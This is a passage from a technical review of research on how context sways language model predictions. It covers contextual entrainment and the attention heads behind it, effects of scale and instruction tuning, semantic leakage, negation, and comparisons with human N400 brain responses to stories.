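To find the attention heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B a switch and trained the switches together. The training rewarded settings that put the right answer further ahead of the distractor and penalized settings that turned off many heads. They call the heads switched off by this training "entrainment heads". They then tested the resulting settings on facts they hadn't used to train the switches.

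For countries and capitals, the search selected 36 heads. This table gives the distractor's average rank among all the tokens the model could predict, where 1 is the highest.

| | Without distracting context | With distracting context |
|---|---|---|
| All heads working | 1,757 | 37.5 |
| 36 heads ablated | 1,707 | 1,290 |

The distracting context normally raised the distractor's logit by 4.24, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads ablated. The right answer ranked first in all four cases.

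A real effect on the scores therefore need not change the output. The context lifted the distractor past about 1,700 other tokens, but greedy decoding would still have produced the correct capital. The correct answer still led by an average of 7.69 logits, which makes it about 2,200 times as probable as the distractor. For the colours of the insides of fruit, the average lead with context was just 0.97 logits, so a rise of the same size in the distractor's score could easily change the answer.

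One example suggests that these heads do more than raise words that have appeared. The context was "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", and the query was about the capital of Nigeria. Berlin ranked second and Moscow fourth. With the heads ablated, Berlin fell to 53rd and Moscow to 68th. "Berlin" wasn't in the prompt, so its high rank can't be entrainment. The heads may also carry information about Germany's capital from the context, or about capitals in general.

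The search also selects different sets of heads on different runs. In five further runs on capitals, it selected between 60 and 96 heads. The heads shared by any two runs made up 32% to 55% of all the heads selected in either run, compared with 3% to 5% expected by chance. This overlap is good evidence that the choice isn't arbitrary, but other heads may be able to perform the same function.

Ablating the 36 heads had little effect on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation. On most other relations, the right answer was among the model's top three choices about as often as before, or more often. The model's top choice was less stable. Its accuracy in naming a landmark's country, for example, fell from 72% to 54.5%. Niu and colleagues discount top-choice accuracy because many queries have several good answers, such as "red" and "green" for apples, but that reason applies less well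 to landmarks.

Each relation had its own set of 30 to 110 heads. Ablating the heads for capitals also reduced entrainment in other relations. For a country's largest city, the reduction was almost as large as from ablating that relation's own heads, but it was much smaller for products and the companies that make them. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines how far heads found in one relation transfer to others.

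### Whole sentences and instruction tuning

Testing a distractor at a single gap is narrow, since models usually write whole sentences. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured how much more probable a sentence becomes as a reply when it has already appeared in the prompt. They averaged the log-probabilities of the sentence's tokens with the context and subtracted the same average without it. They tested 26 models from seven families and found that earlier appearance raised the probability of both factual statements and opinions.

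Suppose the prompt contains "Paris is part of France." and then asks which country Tokyo is in. If the sentence is repeated, the text leading up to its first token, "Paris", has no earlier match. Once "Paris" is in place, induction heads can promote the rest of the sentence because the same tokens followed "Paris" earlier. The sentence measure therefore combines contextual entrainment with sequence copying, and is better understood as a measure of surface repetition.

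For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, log-probability rose by an average of 2.11 per token. If the logarithms are natural, a repeated sentence of six tokens becomes about 300,000 times as probable. It still may not be the most probable reply, because its initial probability may have been very low.

Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely and counted the replies that contained the right answer. These are the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B:

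| Context before the question | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| True statement about another subject | 44.7 | 73.0 |
| False statement about the query's own subject | 22.4 | 55.3 |
| The model's own earlier answer | 75.4 | 80.8 |

The false statements here differ from those of Niu and colleagues. For a question about Tokyo, the context might be "Tokyo is part of France." A model that then answers "France" may have raised the word's probability because it appeared in the context, or may have used the sentence as information about Tokyo. The second possibility involves a conflict between the context and knowledge from training, so we can't conclude that entrainment caused the whole fall to 22.4%.

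True statements about another subject avoid this problem, but free replies can fail for other reasons. The base version of Gemma-2-9B fell from 57.0% to 7.6% after a true statement about another subject, but only to 29.3% after a false one about the query's own subject. Entrainment alone does not explain why the true statement did more damage. A base model may treat the statement as the start of a list and continue the list instead of answering the question.

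Instruction tuning protected accuracy much more than it reduced repetition. The sentence measure was 2.11 for base Llama-3.1-8B and 2.14 for the tuned version, and the tuned versions of Gemma and Mistral were only slightly below their base versions. Niu and colleagues found a similar pattern with single tokens. The scores of random words rose by 4.01 in base Llama-3.1-8B and 4.33 in the tuned version. After an irrelevant sentence, the right answer's score fell by 1.23 in the base model but rose by 0.11 in the tuned one. Tuning may therefore help mainly by keeping the right answer's score high, while the distractor's score still rises by about as much.

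Liu and Chu also looked for heads that matter across relations. They ran a separate search for each of 16 relations and called a head shared if at least eight searches selected it. The shared heads made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. Ablating them cut the sentence measure from 2.02 to 1.11 on average over six models, while ablating the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Ablating the heads selected for each individual relation reduced it almost to zero. Some heads therefore seem to matter for many relations, and others only for certain kinds of fact.

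Repetition doesn't seem to be the only way a stray sentence does harm. Over the same six models, a true statement about another subject lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. Ablating the shared heads raised it only to 64.5%. Ablating the heads for each relation removed nearly all of the measured repetition but raised accuracy only to 62.1%. This second ablation also lowered accuracy by 6.8 points when there was no context, so damage to the network may hide some of the benefit.

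### Larger and smaller models

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) applied the single-token formula to seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Entrainment grew with model size in some contexts and shrank in others.

| Context | Distractor's rise, 111M | Distractor's rise, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about the query's own subject | 9.69 | 2.30 |
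| Related true statement | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant true statement | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The researchers fitted each row with a power law, in which the rise is proportional to the number of parameters raised to an exponent b. For false statements b is −0.33, so doubling the model's size reduces the rise by about 20%. For random words b is +0.22, so doubling the size increases it by about 16%. In six Pythia models the rise changed in the same four directions, but by smaller amounts.

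Kukreja and colleagues propose that larger models are better both at reproducing patterns from the context and at filtering out statements that conflict with what they learned in training. A random word isn't a statement, so only the first ability applies to it. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers didn't look inside the models for the two abilities.

The false statements make the filtering hard to isolate. One prompt has "The capital of Germany is Munich." followed by "The capital of Germany is". Sequence copying, contextual entrainment and using the statement as information would all favour "Munich", so the fall from 9.69 to 2.30 could reflect a change in any of the three.

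Some of the changes in entrainment also come from changes in the distractor's logit without context. In the false-statement condition, this logit rose from 3.65 in the smallest model to 6.19 in the largest, while the logit with context fell from 13.35 to 8.49. The rise therefore accounts for about a third of the apparent fall in entrainment. The logit without context rises at nearly every step up to 6.7 billion parameters in this condition, although the paper describes distractor scores without context as having no consistent trend. For random words, half of the increase in entrainment comes from a lower logit without context.

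The largest model raises the random word's score more than the smallest model does, but is much less likely to write it. With the random word in the context, the right answer's score was 5.54 higher than the random word's in the smallest model and 8.24 higher in the largest. This made the right answer about 250 times as probable as the random word in the smallest model and nearly 3,800 times as probable in the largest.

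Liu and Chu found a different pattern when they compared 20 models from four newer families.

| | Kukreja and colleagues | Liu and Chu |
|---|---|---|
| What they scored | One token at the gap | Every token of a repeated sentence |
| Units | Logits | Log-probability per token |
| Models | Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, up to 13B | Llama-2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, up to 72B |
| Query | Often an unfinished sentence | A question |
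| True statement about another subject | Falls with size | Falls with size |
| False statement about the query's own subject | Falls with size | Rises slightly with size |
| Random word | Rises with size | Not tested |

The two studies agree on true statements and disagree on false ones, but different measures could explain the disagreement even if the models behaved alike. A token's probability can't exceed one, so repetition can raise a sentence's probability more when it starts lower. A larger model probably gives "Tokyo is part of France" a lower probability without context, because it is better at recalling where Tokyo is. If a larger and a smaller model could both copy the sentence almost perfectly once it appeared in context, the larger one would show the bigger rise. True sentences should start with a higher probability in larger models, leaving less room for a rise. This explanation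 fits both of Liu and Chu's trends, but testing it would require the separate scores with and without context.

The prompts also differ in how much text the model must predict. Kukreja and colleagues score the false answer at the point where the model must choose between it and the true one. Across a whole sentence, that choice affects only one or two tokens, and the average also includes easier tokens such as "is" and "of". A large model could barely raise "France" at that point and still show a strong average rise.

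Differences between model families explain the single-token trends less convincingly. In Niu and colleagues' work, the results for the two base Llama-2 models move in the same directions as those for Cerebras-GPT. From 7 to 13 billion parameters, the increase shrinks from 4.10 to 3.63 for related distractors, but grows from 3.05 to 3.84 for irrelevant ones and from 1.89 to 3.91 for random words. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the pattern also appears outside Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. For false statements, the question remains open until someone applies both measures to the same models and prompts.

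Liu and Chu also scored sentences that hadn't appeared in the prompt and didn't answer the question. An opinion in the context raised these sentences' scores by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 per token in the smallest models and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. Larger models may therefore pick up more of a context's topic and style, even where its exact words affect them less.

### Whether entrainment is an error

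In the experiments above, any rise in a distractor's probability counts as a fault, because the researchers chose distractors that couldn't be right. In ordinary text, though, a word that has appeared once is much more likely than usual to appear again. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured this in news articles. A word that has probability p of appearing in a document would have a probability of about p² of appearing twice if its mentions were independent, but Church found that the probability is often closer to p/2.

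If a word has a probability of p = 0.001 of appearing in a document, about 1,000 documents in a million contain it. If mentions were independent, only about one document in the million would contain it twice. If the probability of two mentions were p/2, about 500 would. Once the word has appeared, the chance of a second mention is therefore about one in two, rather than one in a thousand.

Church's title refers to Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama. The chance that an article mentioned "Noriega" was about 0.006, and the chance of two mentions was about three quarters of that. To measure recurrence more generally, Church split each document in half and checked whether a word in the first half was likely to appear in the second. Among Associated Press stories from 1990, 1.5% had "hostages" in the second half, compared with 56% of those that had it in the first half.

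A word's chance of recurring depends much more on which word it is than on how common it is. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally frequent in the 1990 stories, but after a mention in the first half, "Kennedy" appeared in the second half 27% of the time and "except" 4.9% of the time. Distinctive surnames recurred far more than ordinary first names. A model that followed this pattern would greatly raise the probability of names and technical terms that had already appeared, and raise that of function words only a little. Niu and colleagues report averages over their random words, which don't show whether entrainment varies this way.

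These probabilities are for documents and half-documents, while entrainment concerns the next token, so we can't use them to work out how large the rise at a particular gap should be. But a rough calculation shows why a model might learn to raise a word's probability in many places where the word turns out to be wrong. In base Llama-3.1-8B, a random word's average probability rose from 0.00034 to 0.0035. If we treat these averages as a single typical case, the rise adds about 0.005 bits of surprisal when some other token comes next, because the other tokens lose a little probability, and reduces surprisal by about 3.4 bits when the repeated word comes next. The rise therefore lowers average surprisal if the word comes next in more than about one in 730 such places.

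Engineers once built this habit into language models on purpose. A cache language model, a design from speech recognition, keeps a store of recent words and combines two estimates:

P(word) = λ × P from the recent words + (1 − λ) × P from the training text

Suppose "hostages" accounts for two of the last 200 words, giving a recent estimate of 0.01, and the training estimate is 0.0001. With λ at 0.1, the combined probability is 0.00109, about 11 times the training estimate. A word absent from those 200 words loses a tenth of its probability. The copying component that Godey and Artzi add to a transformer mixes probabilities in the same way, but it chooses positions in the text based on the context, while a simple cache only counts words. A second version of the cache uses only the recent estimate for words in the cache and only the training estimate for all others, with a separate weight for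 each estimate.

Church doubted that adding the two estimates could reproduce the pattern in real documents. A word's frequency greatly affects the chance of a first mention but hardly affects the chance of a second. A simple cache also uses the same rule to raise the probability of "except" and "Kennedy" after they appear.

Nothing in the transformer's design raises a word's probability because it has already appeared, so models must learn to do this in training. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) reviews two compatible explanations of repetitive output, repetition in the training text and copying circuits in the trained network. It describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2 while blocking some of its attention to repeated words, to show that repetition in the training data helps cause repetition in the output. Another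 study found that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form. This work concerns loops and sequence copying, but it makes it plausible that entrainment has a similar origin.

Entrainment is therefore a sensible default for predicting ordinary text, where writers seldom put an unrelated word or sentence in front of a question. It becomes an error when a prompt breaks that pattern. Systems that search for documents and add them to a prompt do this regularly, because some of the passages they retrieve have nothing to do with the question. A model that treated such a prompt as ordinary text would raise the probability of the words in those passages too. Whether this does any harm depends on how much more probable the right answer was than the alternatives.

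Church also tested words that hadn't appeared in the first half of a document but did appear in similar documents. These words were more likely than usual to appear in the second half, though less likely than words that had already appeared. A model can therefore predict real text better if, after a word appears, it raises the probability of related words as well as of the word itself.

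## Words drawn in by related meaning

Association makes a word more probable because its meaning is related to something in the text. Unlike contextual entrainment, it can favor words that have not yet appeared. A story that mentions a hospital, for example, may make "nurse" more probable before the word is used. Association also differs from event inference because it does not depend on who did what to whom.

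In "Anna beat Ben at chess. Ben felt ...", "disappointed" is a better continuation than "proud" because Ben lost. Swapping the names in the first sentence makes "proud" the better continuation. Both versions contain the same words, and neither "disappointed" nor "proud" is among them, so association and repetition give little reason for the prediction to change.

### Reordering and negating the text

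An experimenter can measure the change by subtracting the logit of "proud" from the logit of "disappointed" in each version. Suppose the result is 1.5 when Anna wins and −0.5 when Ben wins. "Beat" and "chess" may favour one of the candidates, but they appear in both versions, so their contribution cancels out. The remaining shift of 2 comes from the order of the words. Negation allows a similar comparison, because "Anna did not beat Ben at chess" keeps the content words but removes the reason for disappointment.

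Neither change is a perfect test. A model could pass the reordering test with a crude rule, such as linking the first name with good outcomes, and a negated sentence often leaves many acceptable answers. But if the prediction hardly changes, the model is probably relying on something other than the event described, such as association or its prior expectations about the world.

*What BERT is not* (2019) applies the reordering test to BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of the gap. The test compares a verb's probability in a suitable sentence with its probability after two nouns switch roles. "Served", for example, fits after "which customer the waitress had" but not after "which waitress the customer had". The larger version of BERT gave the verb a higher probability in the suitable sentence for 86.4% of items, and the smaller version for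 75%. When only differences of at least 0.01 in probability were counted, the figures fell to 43.2% and 31.8%. When people filled the same gaps, the share who chose the verb differed between the two versions of the sentence by 0.233 on average. Word order therefore affected BERT's predictions, but often only very slightly.

*A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) compares swapping two participants with replacing one of them. In every model, surprisal changed less after a swap than after a replacement, and GPT-2 Small didn't respond to swaps at all. Association would produce this pattern, because a swap keeps the same words while a replacement brings in a new word with its own associations.

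Early results on negation were worse. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" or a similar word into simple factual statements with a missing word. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". If the published log-probabilities are natural logarithms, it gave "fly" a probability of 61% after "Birds can" and 74% after "Birds cannot". In the largest group, of about 20,000 facts, BERT-large gave the same top answer with and without negation 45% of the time. One version of ELMo, an older model, did so 89% of the time. In most groups, negating a statement changed the ranking of possible answers less than changing its subject did, for instance from Einstein to Newton.

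These completions are weaker evidence of misunderstanding than they may seem. People write that some birds cannot fly, but seldom that birds cannot do algebra, so "fly" may be a good prediction of the text. As Kassner and Schütze point out, the test also doesn't let a model decline to answer. They suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text. When they trained BERT on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative statements, it memorized both kinds but generalized poorly to new ones. After further training to label statements as true or false, it classified all the new ones correctly.

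Negation affects newer models' scores even when their answers are wrong. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as one about an animal that is an amphibian and one about an animal that isn't, with two fixed candidates for each pair. The right candidate scored higher in 92% to 97% of cases without negation, but in only 45% to 58% with it, which is close to chance. Yet in 95% to 98% of pairs, negation moved the difference between the two candidates' logits in the right direction.

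That last measure is lenient. If "frog" leads "mammal" by 5 logits without negation and by 4 with it, the pair counts as a success although "frog" still scores higher. A model that only became less certain after any "not" would do well. Zhou and colleagues found stronger evidence inside two of the models. In more than 80% of examples, attention in the middle layers promoted concepts that fit the whole negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas".

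Attention in later layers interfered with negation by promoting the associated word. When the researchers let these layers attend only to the first and current tokens, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They report the best result across all possible starting layers for this restriction, which may somewhat overstate the gain.

Recent commercial models still have trouble with negated questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated an answer more often when they were confident in it originally.

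Some of these answers may be sensible corrections, since a person who asks what is not the capital of Spain may have mistyped, although the researchers did check that the questions had a clear meaning. Still, these failures are better evidence of trouble with negation than of association, because "Madrid" may come from a recalled fact about Spain rather than from a general pull towards related words.

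### Putting a related word in front

Another test for association puts a single word before an otherwise unchanged sentence. When Kassner and Schütze gave BERT-large "Talk? Birds can", the probability of "talk" rose to about 82% and that of "fly" fell to 8%. They call a misleading word like this a misprime. They tested four kinds of misprime on facts that BERT-large had predicted correctly, and this table shows how far accuracy fell on 7,034 of those facts.

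| What came before the sentence | Example before "Munich is located in" | Fall in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | Dinosaurs? | 22.1 |
| Right answer to a similar question | Somalia? | 48.3 |
| Wrong answer that the model already ranked highly | Prussia? | 59.9 |
| The same, then 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? | 41.2 |

Accuracy started at 100%, so any disturbance could only lower it. The drop after random words is a rough estimate of how much accuracy falls without any relation in meaning. The larger drops aren't due entirely to association either, because the misprime is itself a possible wrong answer. When BERT-large answers "talk" after reading "Talk?", contextual entrainment is enough to explain the error.

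Association is easier to see in the other words that move up the ranking along with the misprime. On a prompt about who owns Lexus, BERT-large ranked Toyota, Renault and Nissan highest. When "Microsoft?" was added in front, the top three became Microsoft, Google and Toyota. Entrainment can't explain the rise of "Google", because that word wasn't in the prompt.

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, used a design better suited to association. People respond faster to "pilot" after seeing "airplane" than after an unrelated word, an effect that psychologists call semantic priming. The researchers took 2,112 such word pairs, added an unrelated word to each, and measured BERT's surprisal at the target in sentences such as "I want to become a ...":

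facilitation = surprisal after the unrelated word − surprisal after the related word

The researchers placed each target word in ten ordinary sentences that ranged from open to highly constraining, as measured by the probability of the most likely word in the gap. An eleventh sentence, "the last word of this sentence is", gave almost no information about the target. Related words raised the target's probability most in this sentence, and the effect shrank as the sentences became more constraining. Synonyms, members of the same category and opposites had the strongest effects. "Shallow" can therefore make "deep" more likely, even though a text that describes something as shallow gives no reason to call it deep.

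The way facilitation is measured explains part of the decline. If the target has a probability of 0.8 after the unrelated word, its surprisal is 0.32 bits, so the related word can't reduce it by more than that. At a probability of 0.01, the related word could reduce it by up to 6.6 bits. Adding the same amount to the target's logit would therefore produce less facilitation in a constraining sentence.

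This limit doesn't explain why related words sometimes made the target less likely. One sentence described a breakfast of eggs, a missing item and toast. With "meteorite" in front, BERT-large gave "bacon" a probability of 78%. With "pork" in front, "bacon" dropped out of the top five, so its probability was about 3% or less. If relatedness were the only influence, "bacon" would have been more likely after "pork". In another case, the related word "drawing" took 88% of the probability itself and displaced the target "painting", which looks like repetition. A related word can thus affect a target in several ways at once, and a constraining sentence doesn't simply remove the effect of association.

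### Semantic leakage

Word associations also affect what models write when a prompt allows many continuations. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024), Gonen, Blevins and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". They call this semantic leakage, which they define as happening when the meaning of words in the prompt unduly influences the output.

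Leak-Rate compares a model's outputs for two prompts. The test prompt contains a concept, here "yellow", and the control prompt, "He works as a", omits it. Software estimates how similar each output is to the concept. The pair scores 1 if the test output is more similar, 0 if the control output is, and 0.5 if they tie. The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage, and a model with no leakage should score 50%.

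The researchers tested 13 models on 109 prompts at four temperatures, normally with ten outputs each. These are the average Leak-Rates for the Llama models, using one of three similarity measures:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.8 | 72.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 71.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 71.6 | 76.3 |

On the same measure, GPT-3.5 scored 74.3, GPT-4 70.8 and GPT-4o 76.9. The Llama models leaked most at temperature 0, while the GPT models showed no clear pattern. Greedy decoding may explain the Llama result, because even a small increase in an associated word's probability can make it the top choice, and the model then writes it every time.

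A Leak-Rate of 76.9% can arise when 54% of the outputs always lean towards the concept and the rest split evenly, so it isn't the percentage of outputs that leaked. Two human judges also gave somewhat lower scores than the automatic measures. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B, the judges' average was 66.7, while the three automatic measures ranged from 71.2 to 77.3.

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, ran the same prompts on four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. With the similarity measure used in the table, the Leak-Rate was 69.3 at 0.5 billion parameters, 75.2 at 1.5 billion, 83.0 at 3 billion and 74.8 at 7 billion. The peak at 3 billion came largely from repetition. For example, after a sentence about "tangerine orange" icing, that model made the candles tangerine orange too. This counts as leakage, although entrainment could explain it.

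A low leakage score can also be misleading. The smallest model wrote that "she" saw a tree in the yard whether a house was black, green, brown or orange. Its score was low because the earlier sentence had little effect on what it wrote.

Emotional tone can leak as well. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (Köprü, Mashal and colleagues, 2025), a small Llama model continued "The painting reveals" with a dark secret about a husband's past when the previous sentence described a woman's angry phone call, but with a faint message when she had only checked her watch. This kind of leakage fell as models within a family got larger, unlike the general trend that Smilga found. This study measured tone, while Smilga's measured similarity to a concept, so there may be no single relationship between model size and leakage.

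Much larger models leak even when told not to. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word and asked each for a short story that didn't mention the word or hint at it. A model then read two stories and chose the one written with a given secret, a task where chance is 50%. It beat chance on stories from five of the seven models, with accuracy from 64% for Grok 4 to 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for Llama 4. The secret word never appeared in a story, which rules out plain repetition. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbed a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

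GPT-5.4 scored 42%, significantly below chance, so its stories tended to resemble the secret less than the alternatives did. A stronger instruction to avoid every association pushed most of the other models below chance too. In both cases, the secret still affected the writing, but in the opposite direction.

Short jokes showed no leakage, often because a model told the same stock joke regardless of the secret. In the Llama family, models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. By default, the model that wrote the stories also guessed the secrets, so the smaller models may have shown no leakage partly because they were bad at guessing.

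### When the influence is undue

Gonen and colleagues use "undue" to mean that the output is more closely related to the prompt than we would expect in natural text. Their score doesn't test this directly, because it compares a model's output with the same model's output on a shorter prompt rather than with human writing.

Writers seldom choose details at random. If a story mentions that a man likes yellow and then turns to his job, a reader may expect a connection. Some leakage could therefore be a reasonable guess about what the author intends. Leakage is more common in instruction-tuned models, which fits this reading, since people who put a detail in a request usually want the answer to use it. Gonen and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that tuning rewards less generic answers. Smilga argues that leakage can make a text more varied and coherent.

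A real connection can still be much too weak to justify the answer. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 0.5% of characters whose job a story mentions are school bus drivers. For a liking for yellow to raise that to 20%, writers would have to mention it about 50 times as often for bus drivers as for other characters.

A guess is harder to defend as fair when it draws on an idiom. In one test prompt, a woman gets "cold feet" when it is her turn to speak, and the next day she stays at home with an injury. GPT-4o chose her ankle as the injured part. The story gives no information about her actual feet, so the idiom would be a reason to choose the ankle only if the author were making a pun.

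Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested whether models are building a profile of one person. They used prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", in which the two sentences are about different people. All nine models had Leak-Rates above 50%, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. This is good evidence against the profile explanation, but the models may still be inferring that the prompt's author put Henry's koalas next to Michael's food for a reason.

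A second experiment in the same paper varied how a person related to a place. "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" gives some information about the person's likely gender, while "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" gives almost none. In four base models, direct involvement such as shopping shifted the log-odds of "she" against "he" towards the stereotype by an average of 0.81, while merely passing or noticing the place shifted them by 0.66. If the logarithms are natural, the odds changed by factors of about 2.2 and 1.9. If the models were inferring gender from who uses such places, the second shift should have been much smaller, so association better explains most of it.

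The secret-word stories also count against the fair-guess reading, because the models had instructions not to hint at the word. But calling a word secret marks it as important, and a model may be bad at following that instruction.

Human continuations of the same prompts would provide the missing comparison. If people's answers were as closely related to the concept as the models' answers, it would be hard to call the influence undue. Another test would be to tell the model that the two sentences came from different documents chosen at random, so that it had no reason to expect a connection. The influence should then disappear if it came from a guess about the author, but remain if it came from association. The experimenter would also have to check that the model used this information, for example by asking it whether the sentences were connected, because a model that ignored it would produce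 the same result as one driven by association.

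## Inferring what follows from an event

Event inference favours a word because it follows from what happened, so it needs some record of the situation. For Tom and the glass, the record would include what fell, what it landed on and what state it is in afterwards. Psychologists call such a record a situation model. It holds the people and things in a text, their properties and relations, and the events that change them. The reader updates it as the text goes on. A situation model of the glass story can include the fact that the glass, rather than the floor, is broken, although neither sentence contains this information.

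Nobody designed a part of a language model to hold such a record, but a model might learn to keep one because it would help predict text. Most of the evidence comes from completions, which association and repetition can also produce. Experiments that examine the numbers inside the network test this more directly, but are fewer.

### What the N400 measures

Much of the work on completions uses stories from research on the N400, a brain response measured with electrodes on the scalp. It is a negative swing in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a person begins to see or hear a word. Every content word produces an N400, and the response is larger when the word fits its context poorly.

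*How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2020) reviews evidence that a supportive context makes the N400 smaller, but a failed prediction doesn't make it larger than it would otherwise be. Surprisal behaves the same way. A word with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 6.6 bits whether the model assigned the other 99% to a single word or spread it over thousands.

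Michaelov and Bergen put the sentences from eleven N400 experiments through two recurrent neural networks, a type of language model that was common before transformers. In most cases, surprisal differed between the same conditions as the N400 did. One mismatch involved "few" and "rarely". People had a smaller N400 when prosecutors accused "defendants" than when they accused "sheriffs", but the difference shrank when the sentence described what few prosecutors do or what prosecutors rarely do. Surprisal at "defendants" didn't change significantly, which resembles BERT's trouble with "not".

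### A peanut in love

The best-known test of how a story changes expectations is an N400 experiment by Nieuwland and Van Berkum, in *When Peanuts Fall in Love* (2006). They tested whether listeners work out what a sentence means by itself before relating it to the story. If so, a sentence that gives human feelings to an object should cause difficulty at first, whatever the story is about.

Forty-two students listened to 60 cartoonlike Dutch stories. In one, a woman sees a smiling peanut that dances and sings about a girl he has just met and is crazy about. The fifth sentence then describes the peanut as either "salted" or "in love", and each student heard one of the two versions. "Salted" is the more ordinary description of a peanut, but in these stories the ordinary descriptions produced the larger N400. The story had made "in love" easier to process than "salted".

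An earlier experiment in the same paper used stories in which a psychotherapist talks to a patient, who is either a sailor or a yacht. "Yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor" in the first sentence, but there was no significant difference in the third and fifth sentences. Those stories mention the yacht in every sentence, so listeners could have become used to the word. This kind of repetition can't explain the peanut result, because neither "salted" nor "in love" occurs earlier in the story.

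Nieuwland and Van Berkum concluded that listeners update their situation model until the peanut has human properties. Almost all the students reported imagining the objects as cartoon characters. One student had taken "peanut" to be the nickname of a person in the story.

### Three explanations of the peanut effect

*Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?* (Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen, 2023) compares one possible explanation, a situation model, with two simpler ones.

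Lexical priming is association between individual words. Words in the story such as "singing", "crazy" and "cute" may together favour "in love" more strongly than "peanut" favours "salted". Event-level priming is association with the kind of event described. In an experiment by Metusalem and colleagues (2012), people read about a visit to an art museum in which the narrator waited in a long "painting" or a long "toothbrush". Neither word makes sense there, but their brain responses showed more preparation for "painting", which goes with museums. Similarly, a story about a new romance could favour "in love" for whoever the next sentence describes.

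All three explanations predict the original result. Their predictions would differ if the story kept nearly the same words but had the peanut listen while the woman sang about a man she had just met.

| Explanation | What favours "in love" | "The peanut was in love" when the woman is the one singing |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical priming | Single words in the story | Stays about as probable |
| Event-level priming | The kind of event | Stays about as probable |
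| Situation model | What the story tells us about the peanut | Becomes less probable |

The original materials have no such version. Michaelov and colleagues instead tested whether systems that learn only from text could produce the human pattern. They gave the 60 stories to six Dutch language models and measured the surprisal of the two descriptions after the full story and in the final sentence alone, which measures the world-knowledge prior.

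They distinguished two possible effects of the story. Suppose the surprisal of "in love" is 8 bits higher than that of "salted" when the sentence appears alone. If the story cuts the difference to 2 bits, it has a reduction effect, and "salted" is still the more probable word. If the story makes "in love" 2 bits less surprising than "salted", it has a reversal effect, which is what Nieuwland and Van Berkum found in people.

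All six models showed the reduction effect, but only the two GPT-2 models, medium and large, showed a statistically significant reversal. In the other four, two GPT-Neo models and two BERT-type models, the strong preference for the ordinary description disappeared, but no reliable preference for the other description replaced it. One of the BERT-type models would also have shown a significant reversal without the correction for running several tests. Each model was scored only on words in its own vocabulary, and for these reasons Michaelov and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about which design does better.

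The second half of the paper uses word vectors instead of a language model. A word vector is a list of numbers that reflects which other words a word tends to occur with, so words used in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. For each story, Michaelov and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the words before the critical one, then measured the cosine distance between this average and the vector for "in love" or "salted". The distance is small when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

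An average of word vectors ignores word order, so it can't represent who sang about whom. Even so, all three sets of Dutch word vectors tested showed the reduction effect, and two showed the reversal. On this measure, the story's words are closer to "in love" than to "salted".

The control shows that lexical priming alone can produce an effect in the same direction as the human result. It doesn't show that GPT-2 or the students relied on lexical priming, and Michaelov and colleagues didn't test whether priming predicts the size of the N400 for individual stories. But the control weakens van Berkum's (2008) argument from the peanut story, which he used as an example of how a word's fit with the current topic matters more than priming between words or general knowledge of the world.

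Other stories are harder to explain by association. In one story from *Semantic Integration in Sentences and Discourse* (van Berkum, Hagoort and Brown, 1999), Jane's brother is very quick, but Jane tells him that he was exceptionally slow. Association with the story should help "slow", because it is closely related to "quick", yet words that contradicted their stories in this way produced a clear N400 effect. Repetition could still explain part of this effect if the word that fits the story also closely matches a word in it.

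### Repetition and single clues

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, translated the Dutch stories about talking objects into English and used them to test ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families, with up to 30 billion parameters.

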